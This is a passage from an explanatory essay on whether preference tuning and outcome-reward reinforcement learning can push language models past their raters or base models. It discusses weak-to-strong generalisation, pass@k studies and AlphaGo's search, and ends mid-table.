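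$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Such implicit reward models tend to rank answers less accurately than ordinary ones. Swamy and colleagues also found this, and attributed it to the policy having to learn the harder skill of writing. Razin and colleagues show that a policy can learn to rank answers without learning to write them, because its score for an answer depends on how much the answer's probability has changed since the start of training. If training doubles the probability of a correct answer from one in a billion to two in a billion, and halves that of a wrong one, the model ranks the correct answer higher by a margin of $\beta \ln 4$ but will still almost never write it.

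Razin and colleagues confirmed this with the round-trip problem, which mathematicians call finding a Hamiltonian cycle. A small language model trained in this way told valid trips from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new maps, slightly better than an ordinary reward model's 98.0%, but it produced no valid trips of its own. The researchers instead blame the implicit model's reliance on the particular words in an answer. When they paraphrased or translated the answers, the implicit model usually lost more accuracy than an ordinary reward model did.

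This weakens the account of why DPO's judgements are worse. It doesn't undermine Swamy and colleagues' two tests, but it suggests another explanation for the main result, which is that a separate reward model helps because it responds to meaning more than to wording. On either account, a network can learn good judgement from people without first learning to write well.

### Averaging out individual mistakes

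Selection works with a single judge. The combined verdict of many judges can be much more accurate than the verdict of any one of them. Suppose each judge picks the better of two answers 60% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 25 about 85%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. A model trained on the majority's choices would therefore learn from more accurate judgements than any one of the judges makes alone.

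Real raters fall short of this. Stiennon and colleagues found that a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. If the labellers' errors had been independent and the researchers had always been right, the majority would have reached 81%. Some comparisons are harder than others, the researchers disagreed among themselves, and the labellers probably shared some of their mistakes.

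Developers seldom pay 25 people to make the same comparison. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label for each, so the reward model had to average across labellers. Because it fits a single rule to tens of thousands of choices, one labeller's quirks tend to cancel out another's. In their study, the reward model didn't average especially well. On news summaries, the larger reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, about as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). A reward model that always predicted the majority's view would have agreed with individual labellers more often.

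A bias that raters share doesn't average out. Suppose a confident wrong answer misleads most people on some questions, so that each rater is right only 40% of the time. A majority of 25 raters is then right about 15% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that further. Stiennon and colleagues report that labellers in an earlier OpenAI project liked summaries that copied sentences from the original. The labellers rated the resulting models highly, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. The later project addressed this by changing the judging, giving its labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback.

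Averaging can also improve a model that only imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models only to predict the next character in records of chess games played on Lichess, without giving them the rules. They trained one model on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker levels.

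The first two models reached ratings of about 1500, well above any player they had learned from. They did so only at a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable continuation almost every time instead of sampling in proportion to the probabilities.

Suppose three players each find the good move in some position 40% of the time, and otherwise each makes a different blunder. A perfect imitator of all three gives the good move a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. If it samples from these probabilities, it plays no better than the players do, but if it always takes the most probable move, it plays the good one every time. Zhang and colleagues proved more generally that a perfect imitator that samples this way can't beat the best of the people it imitates, at least when each contributes equally in every situation.

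The third model didn't surpass its players. The researchers' explanation is that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who makes random errors. The stronger group's moves also varied less, so a majority vote had less disagreement to resolve.

The study bears on the premise that imitation can't supply better answers than people gave, though it isn't direct evidence about preference tuning because these models had no judge. A model can outplay everyone it imitates, as long as their mistakes differ. But every good move it played was one that at least some of those players would have found. Zhang and colleagues say so explicitly, and describe the effect as "just denoising of errors", with no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

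### Learning more than the labels contain

A model won't necessarily learn the errors in its labels, even when they are consistent. Suppose a teacher who is weak at grammar marks sentences as correct or incorrect. A pupil who has read widely may realise that the marks are meant to show which sentences are grammatical, and judge this better than the teacher does. A pretrained model might likewise use human labels to identify the task, then apply what it learned in pretraining.

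Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in the role of the human judge. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on the correct answers, to find out what it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

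$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers scores 90%, then training on the small model's labels has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. A large model that only copied the small model's answers would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

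The large models almost always beat their supervisors, but by how much depended on the task.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, such as commonsense reasoning and sentiment | About half for GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2; nearly 80% with an added confidence term |
| Chess puzzles | Above 40% when the supervisor was only slightly weaker; near zero for the weakest supervisors |
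| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | Roughly 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The confidence term rewarded the student for keeping its own predictions when they conflicted with the labels. It made the student copy fewer of its supervisor's mistakes, as the teacher-and-pupil account would predict.

The last row is the most relevant, because a reward model's job is to predict preferences. If the supervisor were right 65% of the time and the ceiling were 75%, a recovery of 10% would mean the student was right 66% of the time. Training in several steps through models of intermediate size helped with the chess puzzles but not with reward modelling. More labels may not help either. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first, then got worse before the end of its first pass through the data as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes.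 Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, simple training of this kind should lead the student to imitate the supervisor perfectly, making the recovery zero.

Theoretical work supports similar conclusions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. It also shows that the student's accuracy depends on the quality of the weak teacher, and that training too long on the teacher's labels can be harmful.

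Jan Leike, who worked on both the Atari experiments and the weak-to-strong study, called the reward-modelling result "some amount of evidence that RLHF will not, in fact, scale" in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He added that he was reasoning by analogy, since people differ from small models, and that human raters could usually still tell whether a chatbot's reply was good. He also thought that evaluating work was easier than producing it, even for something as hard as alignment research, and hoped to extend people's judgement with AI assistants that point out flaws.

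These experiments may overstate how well the method would work with human supervisors, for two reasons. A model might learn human errors more easily than a small model's errors, because it has read so much human writing. The large models had also already read text by people who were good at these tasks, so weak labels only had to bring out an existing ability. The training text would contain no such examples of a superhuman ability. Burns and colleagues raise both problems, and they describe the supervisor's role as eliciting what the student knows. Weak-to-strong generalisation can therefore help a model get past a rater's mistakes, but it is much less clear that it can give the model abilities it lacked.

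### Which ceilings this removes

This case clearly refutes a cap at "human level" in one of the term's four senses, the level the raters could reach themselves. Raters trained a robot to do backflips that they would have struggled to demonstrate, and labellers preferred tuned models' summaries to the ones Reddit users had written. Nobody asked the labellers to write summaries, so the second result doesn't show that theirs would have been worse, but the arithmetic of selection gives no reason to expect their own writing ability to limit the model.

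The case only partly overcomes the objection that a model can't surpass what its raters can recognise. Averaging can take a model past the judgement of any individual rater, but it can't correct a mistake that most raters make, such as underappreciating a strategy, which is Silver and Sutton's example. Generalisation from weak labels could correct some shared mistakes if the model can already judge those cases better than the raters and training stops before it learns their errors. But the recovery on preference data is about 10%, which looks too small to rely on.

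This evidence doesn't settle whether models can surpass the best human experts. The Atari systems beat a game tester, who had performed poorly at one of the two games, and the chess models reached the level of a club player. The mechanisms don't rule out going further. A model that starts close to expert level could pass it by selection, provided its judges can still tell excellent work from good work.

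None of these experiments produced anything that people didn't already know. Selection could in principle produce new knowledge, for example if a mathematician checked and rewarded a new proof. But the model would first have to write that proof, even if only once in many thousands of attempts, because a judge can only evaluate answers that the model produces.

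## The case that reinforcement learning cannot exceed the base model

With outcome rewards, a program scores the answers instead of human raters, so it can reward a correct answer whose merits no person would have seen. But the model still has to produce that answer first. Some researchers conclude that outcome rewards replace the limit of human judgement with the limit of what the base model can already do. On this view, reinforcement learning makes a model give its best answers more often but doesn't add better ones.

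Reinforcement learning could still take a model past human level even if it cannot exceed what the base model can do. Suppose a base model could write a proof beyond most mathematicians, but succeeded only once in several hundred attempts. Training it to succeed every time would produce a system better than most mathematicians. If the sceptics are right that new abilities come only from pretraining, longer reinforcement learning runs will eventually stop helping until developers pretrain a better base model.

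### Counting successes over many attempts

Most of the evidence comes from giving models many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary single-attempt accuracy. If a model solves a problem in a fraction $p$ of its samples, and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

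$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Pass@k for a whole test is the average of this over its problems.

Suppose a test has only two problems, one in geometry and one in counting, and the base model solves each in 1% of samples. Its pass@1 is 1%. The chance that 256 attempts at one problem all fail is $0.99^{256}$, or about 8%, so pass@256 is about 92%. If training raises the success rate on the geometry problem to 60% and lowers the rate on the counting problem to zero, mean pass@1 rises to 30%, but mean pass@256 falls to 50% because no number of attempts will now solve the counting problem.

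| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% |
| 8 | 8% | 50% |
| 64 | 47% | 50% |
| 256 | 92% | 50% |

The two curves cross at about 69 attempts. Training must therefore have lowered the success rate on at least one problem, since a model that improved on every problem would lead at every $k$.

Real tests estimate the curve from a fixed number of samples. If $c$ of the $n$ samples for a problem are correct, the chance that a random $k$ of them include a correct one is

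$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With 3 correct answers among 256 samples, for example, the estimate for 64 attempts is 58%.

### The crossing curves

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted these curves for a range of open models before and after training on outcome rewards. Other groups had trained and released most of the models.

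| Task | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion | Six sets, from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to AIME 2024 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista and MathVision |

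The mathematics experiments started from a true base model, but the programming and image experiments started from a model that had already had some tuning, because reinforcement learning on a raw base model tends to be unstable in those areas. Both models in each pair received the same prompts, without worked examples, and had up to 1,024 attempts at the hardest problems.

The trained models solved more problems than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models solved more when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems with a lot of physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. Two models known for strong AIME results solved nearly 30 percentage points more of AIME 2024 than their base models on a single attempt, but the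 base models also overtook them with more attempts. Over many attempts at that exam's 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In one stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved only one that its base model had not.

The team also ran its own training on 2,000 competition problems and watched the two measures move apart.

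| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues describe the base model's eventual lead as consistent, but their results include exceptions. When they compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six scored 0.2 to 1.2 points above the base model on MATH500 at $k=256$. On the new competition problems, one of the six led by 0.6 points and two others by 0.1. These margins are small and the base model already solved 96% of MATH500, so the exceptions don't show new abilities. They do suggest that training doesn't automatically reduce coverage.

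The comparison with distillation is harder to reconcile with the view that reinforcement learning can exceed the base model. DeepSeek had fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model to imitate R1's reasoning, and the result beat the base model at every $k$. So the small network could learn abilities that its base model lacked, but reinforcement learning hadn't produced them. However, distillation only shows that R1 had abilities to pass on. R1's reasoning had itself come largely from reinforcement learning on a much bigger base model, and the comparison can't show how much of that reasoning the bigger model was already capable of.

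### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer, and more attempts make this more likely. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues took the problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts and manually read every solution that reached the correct answer. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. The trained model had also solved 25, with at least one sound solution for 23. On AIME 2024, after removing problems the model could guess without reasoning, they found sound solutions to five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six. The curves also crossed on programming problems,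 where luck is a poor explanation because code rarely passes a full set of tests by accident.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different result using a stricter version of pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on outcome rewards. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but on the stricter measure the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The 2025 exam is the better test because it took place after the base model's training data ended.

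The lead was small on MATH-500 and on another competition set, where the base model could already write sound solutions within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, possibly because its training included only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

Rewarding correct answers should also improve a model's reasoning, because sound arguments tend to reach correct answers more often than flawed ones. Suppose sound arguments reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10% of the time, and that 20% of the model's arguments are sound. The average reward is then 0.26. In a large group, a sound argument gets an average GRPO advantage of +1.46 and a flawed one −0.36, even though the verifier checks only the answer. Wen and colleagues prove this in general, assuming that sound reasoning is more likely to give correct answers. The proof covers only the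 training questions, and it fails where a flawed shortcut reaches the right answer more often than a sound argument. In their own training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier questions correctly, but a substantial share of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

The strength of the AIME result depends on how reliably the solutions were judged. There were too many to read by hand, so a language model with 8 billion parameters marked them. The researchers had it mark each solution several times, compared strict and lenient ways of combining the verdicts, and checked some of its hardest decisions themselves. However, the judge had learned its reasoning from a model trained with outcome rewards, and could be more likely to accept arguments in a similar style. The result makes guessing a plausible explanation for some of the base model's late successes on AIME, but it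 doesn't explain the programming curves or the sound solutions that Yue's team found.

### Why an unsolved problem gives no signal

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a question if every answer in the group is wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the probability that a group of $G$ answers contains both right and wrong ones:

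$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G.$$

With groups of 16, the size DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the formula gives these values:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that a group teaches anything |
|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 15%, or about one group in 7 |
| 0.1% | 1.6%, or about one group in 63 |
| One in a million | 0.0016%, or about one group in 62,500 |

R1-Zero's entire run produced about 5.3 million answers. If the model had had a one-in-a-million chance of solving each question, the verifier would have marked about five of those answers correct.

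Pretraining makes reinforcement learning possible, because a network that wrote random tokens would almost never receive a reward. Yue and colleagues argue that pretraining also restricts what the policy will find. Nearly all the answers the policy samples follow patterns learned in pretraining. Answers that stray far from those patterns are usually nonsense, so training makes them less likely. The same pressure could explain why a model stops solving some problems it used to solve. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so strengthening an approach that works on most problems can weaken a rarer approach that a few need.

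However, this argument shows only that a model can't learn from a problem while it keeps failing it. The model may still learn something from other problems that lets it succeed. It may also learn from a problem that looks unsolvable. Cai and colleagues calculate that after 256 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, about one group in six would contain a correct answer.

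### Long solutions from short steps

Multi-step problems are the most obvious place for learning to carry over. If a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it completes the solution $0.3^5$, or 0.24%, of the time. If training raises the rate per step to 70%, the model completes it 17% of the time. The model can practise the steps on short problems, where it often succeeds, without ever training on a correct solution to a long one.

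Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with four made-up systems of rules, so that the models couldn't rely on remembered answers. In one of them, based on the rotors of the Enigma cipher machine, combining the settings A, C, Z and B, B, C gives B, D, B. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the chains that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on those solved chains was about 60%. The success rate on a chain also closely followed the product of the success rates on its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

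This is good evidence that practice on solvable problems can make other problems solvable. A sceptic could answer that the base models might have solved the chains with more attempts. In the five-step example, a success rate of 0.24% gives a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and a 91% chance in 1,000. But this objection gets weaker as chains get longer. With 20 steps and a 30% chance of success on each, the model would succeed about once in 29 billion attempts, whereas at 90% per step it would succeed 12% of the time. No realistic number of samples from the base model would make up that difference. For long tasks, making each step more reliable can therefore be the same as giving the model a new ability.

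The Llama and Gemma models also became worse at some single operations they had already mastered, and the Qwen models had milder losses. Wang and colleagues attribute these losses to training for the average reward, which can rise even as performance on particular problems falls.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results with the crossing curves. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Standard mathematics and programming tests fail the first condition because pretraining data is full of similar problems, while made-up rule systems easily meet it.

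### Supplying the missing signal

If the difficulty is that the model never produces a correct answer to reward on hard problems, developers can try to get it to a first success another way. Cai and colleagues give the model 256 attempts at each training problem, several times over, and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems near or just past the model's limit, and the researchers fine-tune the model on those solutions. They then apply ordinary GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty, and repeat the cycle three times.

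The curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, across five models and three mathematics tests. Ordinary training on outcome rewards lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had failed a combined 538 test problems. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 problems that they had previously solved.

The method mixes reinforcement learning with distillation, which Yue's team had found could add abilities. The researchers didn't test the teacher's solutions without the reinforcement learning that followed, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. But a few dozen solutions per round is far fewer than ordinary distillation uses, so copying alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

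The starting scores raise a more serious doubt. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, got 0% of AIME 2024 right on a single attempt and only 15% of the much easier MATH500. Wen's team had used this same model to mark the reasoning in AIME solutions, so scores that low suggest the test cut off its answers or failed to read them. The paper doesn't give a length limit, and its tables also give conflicting values for some single-attempt scores. Part of the gain may therefore come from models learning to finish and present their answers.

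*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no stronger model. The researchers train one copy of a model to break hard questions into easier ones, rewarding it if a solver that sees the sub-questions gets the original question right at least once in several tries. A second model practises with these hints on questions it mostly fails, and the researchers train it to write its successful solutions without them. Sub-questions raised pass@k even before this training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models already had the knowledge to solve these problems but couldn't combine it unaided. That is consistent with the sceptics' view that the knowledge comes from the base model, but the method also lets reinforcement learning use problems that would otherwise have given it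 no signal.

### Longer training

Yue's team trained for 450 steps, while R1-Zero's run lasted 10,400, so perhaps the sceptical studies stopped too early. The main support for this comes from ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, which concluded that long, carefully controlled training expands what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL found new patterns of reasoning after training and suggested that earlier runs had stuck to one subject and ended before real exploration began. ProRL also acknowledged some loss of coverage on pass@k.

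Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested the project's second model, ProRL v2, along with 19 other released models. All 20 had started from models that already wrote long chains of reasoning. Any test limits how many tokens a model can write, and an unfinished answer scores zero, so Yang split each gain in single-attempt accuracy into three parts:

- Finishing is the part that comes from answering before the limit.
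- Reliability is the part that comes from being right more often once finished.
- Reach is the part from problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same count in reverse.

With the length limits used in training, average accuracy on physics problems rose by 4.6 points, of which finishing contributed 1.7, reliability 2.6 and reach 0.3. For ProRL v2, finishing accounted for the whole gain. Across all the models and all four sets of physics and mathematics problems, reach never contributed more than 2.1 points. The number of training steps also had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with the number of problems a model newly solved with any regularity.

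Whether a model finishes a problem depends partly on how many tokens the test allows. Yang selected problems on which the trained models beat their starting models, 68% to 44%, under a limit of about 4,000 tokens. With a limit of 64,000, the starting models scored 80%. Apparent cases of new ability also tended to disappear on inspection. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, five still appeared to show new ability after more sampling and a reading of the solutions.

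Using only eight attempts should make new abilities easier to find, since the starting model gets fewer chances to match them. The choice of starting models matters more, because many had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model. Reinforcement learning may therefore have had less to add than it would with a raw base model.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a smaller study, found signs of both effects. It examined 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But in another run, training for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the researchers call a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. Because that figure is accuracy and not pass@k, it can't show whether the model solved any problems it previously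 couldn't solve even with many attempts.

### Which choices carry the gain

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's best answers more frequent, a similar effect should be possible without training. One method, power sampling, draws whole responses in proportion to the base model's probability for each, raised to some power, so likely responses become much more likely. If three responses have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, raising these to the fourth power and rescaling gives 87%, 11% and 2%.

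Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared power sampling with reinforcement learning. Their main models were Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with GRPO. Training raised single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the easier MATH-500, power sampling achieved about a fifth of the gain from training. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement, even over always choosing the most probable next token.

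This would be expected if the base model's most likely response to a hard problem is usually wrong. If the 20% response in the example above is correct, a verifier would reward it, but power sampling would still cut its share to 2%. The sampling method may also be partly at fault, because the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

The researchers then generated text using both models. At each position where the models' most probable next tokens differed, they used the trained model's token. Everywhere else, they sampled from the base model.

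| Method on 120 AIME problems | Single-attempt accuracy | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Trained model's choice where the two differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

Using the trained model's choices for about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain. The trained model usually opened with "Alright, I have this problem", and making the base model start with the single word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain without any training. This strongly suggests that part of the gain comes from getting the base model into the right mode of working.

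The remaining choices were harder to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its accuracy to 4.5%. Using the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, after the same opening, gave 14.7%. So the benefit depended on which token the trained model chose and when. The choices were also numerous in absolute terms, with about 240 replacements per response in a sample of successful responses. Three quarters of these were ordinary changes of wording.

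The combined model also kept more variety than the trained one. At 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the combined model 67.5%. The combined model's lead is statistically significant over the trained model but not over the base model. The result suggests that the loss of coverage is partly avoidable, because a model can keep most of the improvement in accuracy without it. Zhang and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove that training created solutions the base model could never have written.

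### What success in 256 attempts means

A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so pass@k approaches 100% for any model as $k$ grows, unless the sampling method rules out unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, but reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts is a realistic budget. That is a fair reply, but it makes the ceiling depend on the choice of budget.

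The number of attempts allowed can change the conclusion. In the two-problem example, suppose training had lowered the success rate on the counting problem to 0.1% instead of zero. With 256 attempts, the trained model would have only a 23% chance of solving that problem at least once, and it would seem to have mostly lost the ability. With 4,096 attempts, the chance would be 98%.

Whether one success in 256 attempts counts as an ability also depends on the use. If a proof checker can test every attempt, someone can sample 256 proofs and keep the one that passes, using 256 times the compute of a single attempt. Without a checker, the user has no good way to find the right answer among the 256. Nobody would say that a doctor who made the correct diagnosis once in 256 tries could diagnose the disease. By that standard, raising a success rate from 1% to 60% creates an ability, even if the base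 model could succeed with enough attempts.

The sceptics ask whether the ideas came from pretraining. Large-$k$ tests can show that an ability was already present, but they are weak evidence that one is new. If the base model writes a sound solution even once in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning didn't have to supply the idea. If it fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate may still be around 1%, so the idea may already have been there.

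### From small open models to frontier training

Most of these studies use models with at most 32 billion parameters because, as Wen and colleagues note, larger runs cost too much. The training runs are also small. Based on its stated settings, Yue's run produced about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total. Developers of leading models have since made their runs much longer.

A larger base model could make it easier or harder for reinforcement learning to exceed it. The larger model solves more problems at least occasionally, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to build on. For the same reason, the base model does better when it gets hundreds of attempts, so the trained model has a harder standard to beat. Yang's set included a model with 32 billion parameters, and its reach on physics was 1.3 points, or 0.4 when a more careful judge marked the answers. That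 result shows no sign of a turning point, but it is weak evidence about models many times larger.

Frontier training may differ in kind as well as in size from the training that Yue and colleagues tested. In their tests, a model writes one answer and the verifier marks it. An agent that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again gets information from outside the model, and can succeed where no single answer from the base model would have. Yue and colleagues name this kind of interaction, better exploration and continued scaling as possible ways past the limit, and they restrict their conclusion to "current" methods.

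Outsiders usually can't compare leading commercial models with their base versions, because the companies don't release the base versions. Frontier systems have solved open mathematical problems since these studies began, which is hard to reconcile with a low limit on their abilities, but we can't tell from a solution which stage of training made it possible. To find out, someone would have to give the base model the same problem, with the same tools and a very large number of attempts.

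## Whether the comparison with Go holds

Go is the main example used to argue for outcome rewards. Programs that learned from wins and losses surpassed the best human players, and Karpathy's thought experiment suggests that a program trained on people's opinions of positions would not have. But the Go programs had advantages that language models mostly lack, most importantly a search procedure that improved on the network's own moves.

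### From human games to random play

The first AlphaGo started by imitating people. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30 million positions from games on an internet Go server, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself. Training made its moves more probable if it won the game and less probable if it lost, and RLVR does roughly the same to the tokens of an answer. The resulting network beat the one trained only on human moves in more than 80% of games.

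The finished AlphaGo combined its networks with search. The network trained to imitate human moves was more useful for suggesting moves to examine than the self-play network, although the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because people pick a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. This resembles the loss of coverage that Yue's team later found in language models. The self-play network's games were still better than the imitator's for training a network to estimate who was winning.

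*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human games. It started with random weights and only the rules. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

In the experiment most directly relevant to the dispute, the team also trained a network of the same design on human games and let it play with the same kind of search.

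| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength | Better at first | Better within 24 hours |

(The second row follows the paper's tables. A sentence in its text has the human-trained network predicting winners better.)

So the network that was worse at predicting professionals' moves was the better player. Some of its departures from professional play were improvements, and it came to prefer corner sequences that nobody had known before. Human beginners learn early about ladders, a kind of capturing race that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

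The result is evidence against imitation, but amateurs played most of the human games, so it doesn't show how well a network could play by copying champions. It isn't evidence about preference tuning, because nobody rated any positions.

A Go program that starts by imitating people can still far surpass them once it trains on results. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat Master 89–11, but Master also used hand-designed features, so its human starting point may not explain the margin. Master's success weakens the case for Silver's current plan to drop pretraining altogether.

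AlphaZero applied the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. It beat the strongest programs in all three, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), but it needed a separate network for each game, and a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

### How search improves the network

AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses it as follows:

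1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of imagined moves. At each point it picks the move with the best total of two numbers, the average result found so far and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves the network considers likely and shrinks as the search tries them.
2. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning there. The program adds this estimate to the average for every move along the line.
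3. After 1,600 such lines, the program chooses its real move according to how often the search tried each option.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards the search's choices, and its estimates towards the actual result.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the loss for each position is

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

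where $v$ is the network's estimate of the result, $z$ is the actual result (+1 or −1), $p_a$ is the network's probability for move $a$, and $\pi_a$ is the share the search gave it.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. The search finds that A loses a group of stones six moves later, so it tries B 1,200 times, A 300 times and C 100 times. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards those proportions, which are 75% for B, 19% for A and 6% for C. The next time a similar position comes up, the network favours B before any search, so the search can look further ahead.

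The program improves by working out the consequences of moves. The rules of Go determine those consequences, so the program can use computing power to produce better training examples for its network without human input. Search also made a large difference in play. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network alone, which is the closest counterpart to a language model writing a single answer, was slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

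The outcome of Karpathy's thought experiment depends on the choice of game and on whether his imagined program can search. Chess programs were superhuman long before AlphaZero, and the strongest combined search with human-written rules for judging positions. Human judgement of positions therefore doesn't limit a program to human level if the program can look far enough ahead. AlphaZero's judgement was much better, however. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it examined 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for its opponent, Stockfish. Many researchers thought that combining search with a way of judging positions was hopeless in Go, because the game was too complex.

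### Five things that made Go easy to learn

| What helped | In Go | In tasks with an automatic check | In open-ended writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | The effect of every move is known | Code and formal proofs have them, but informal arguments don't | None for how a reader will react |
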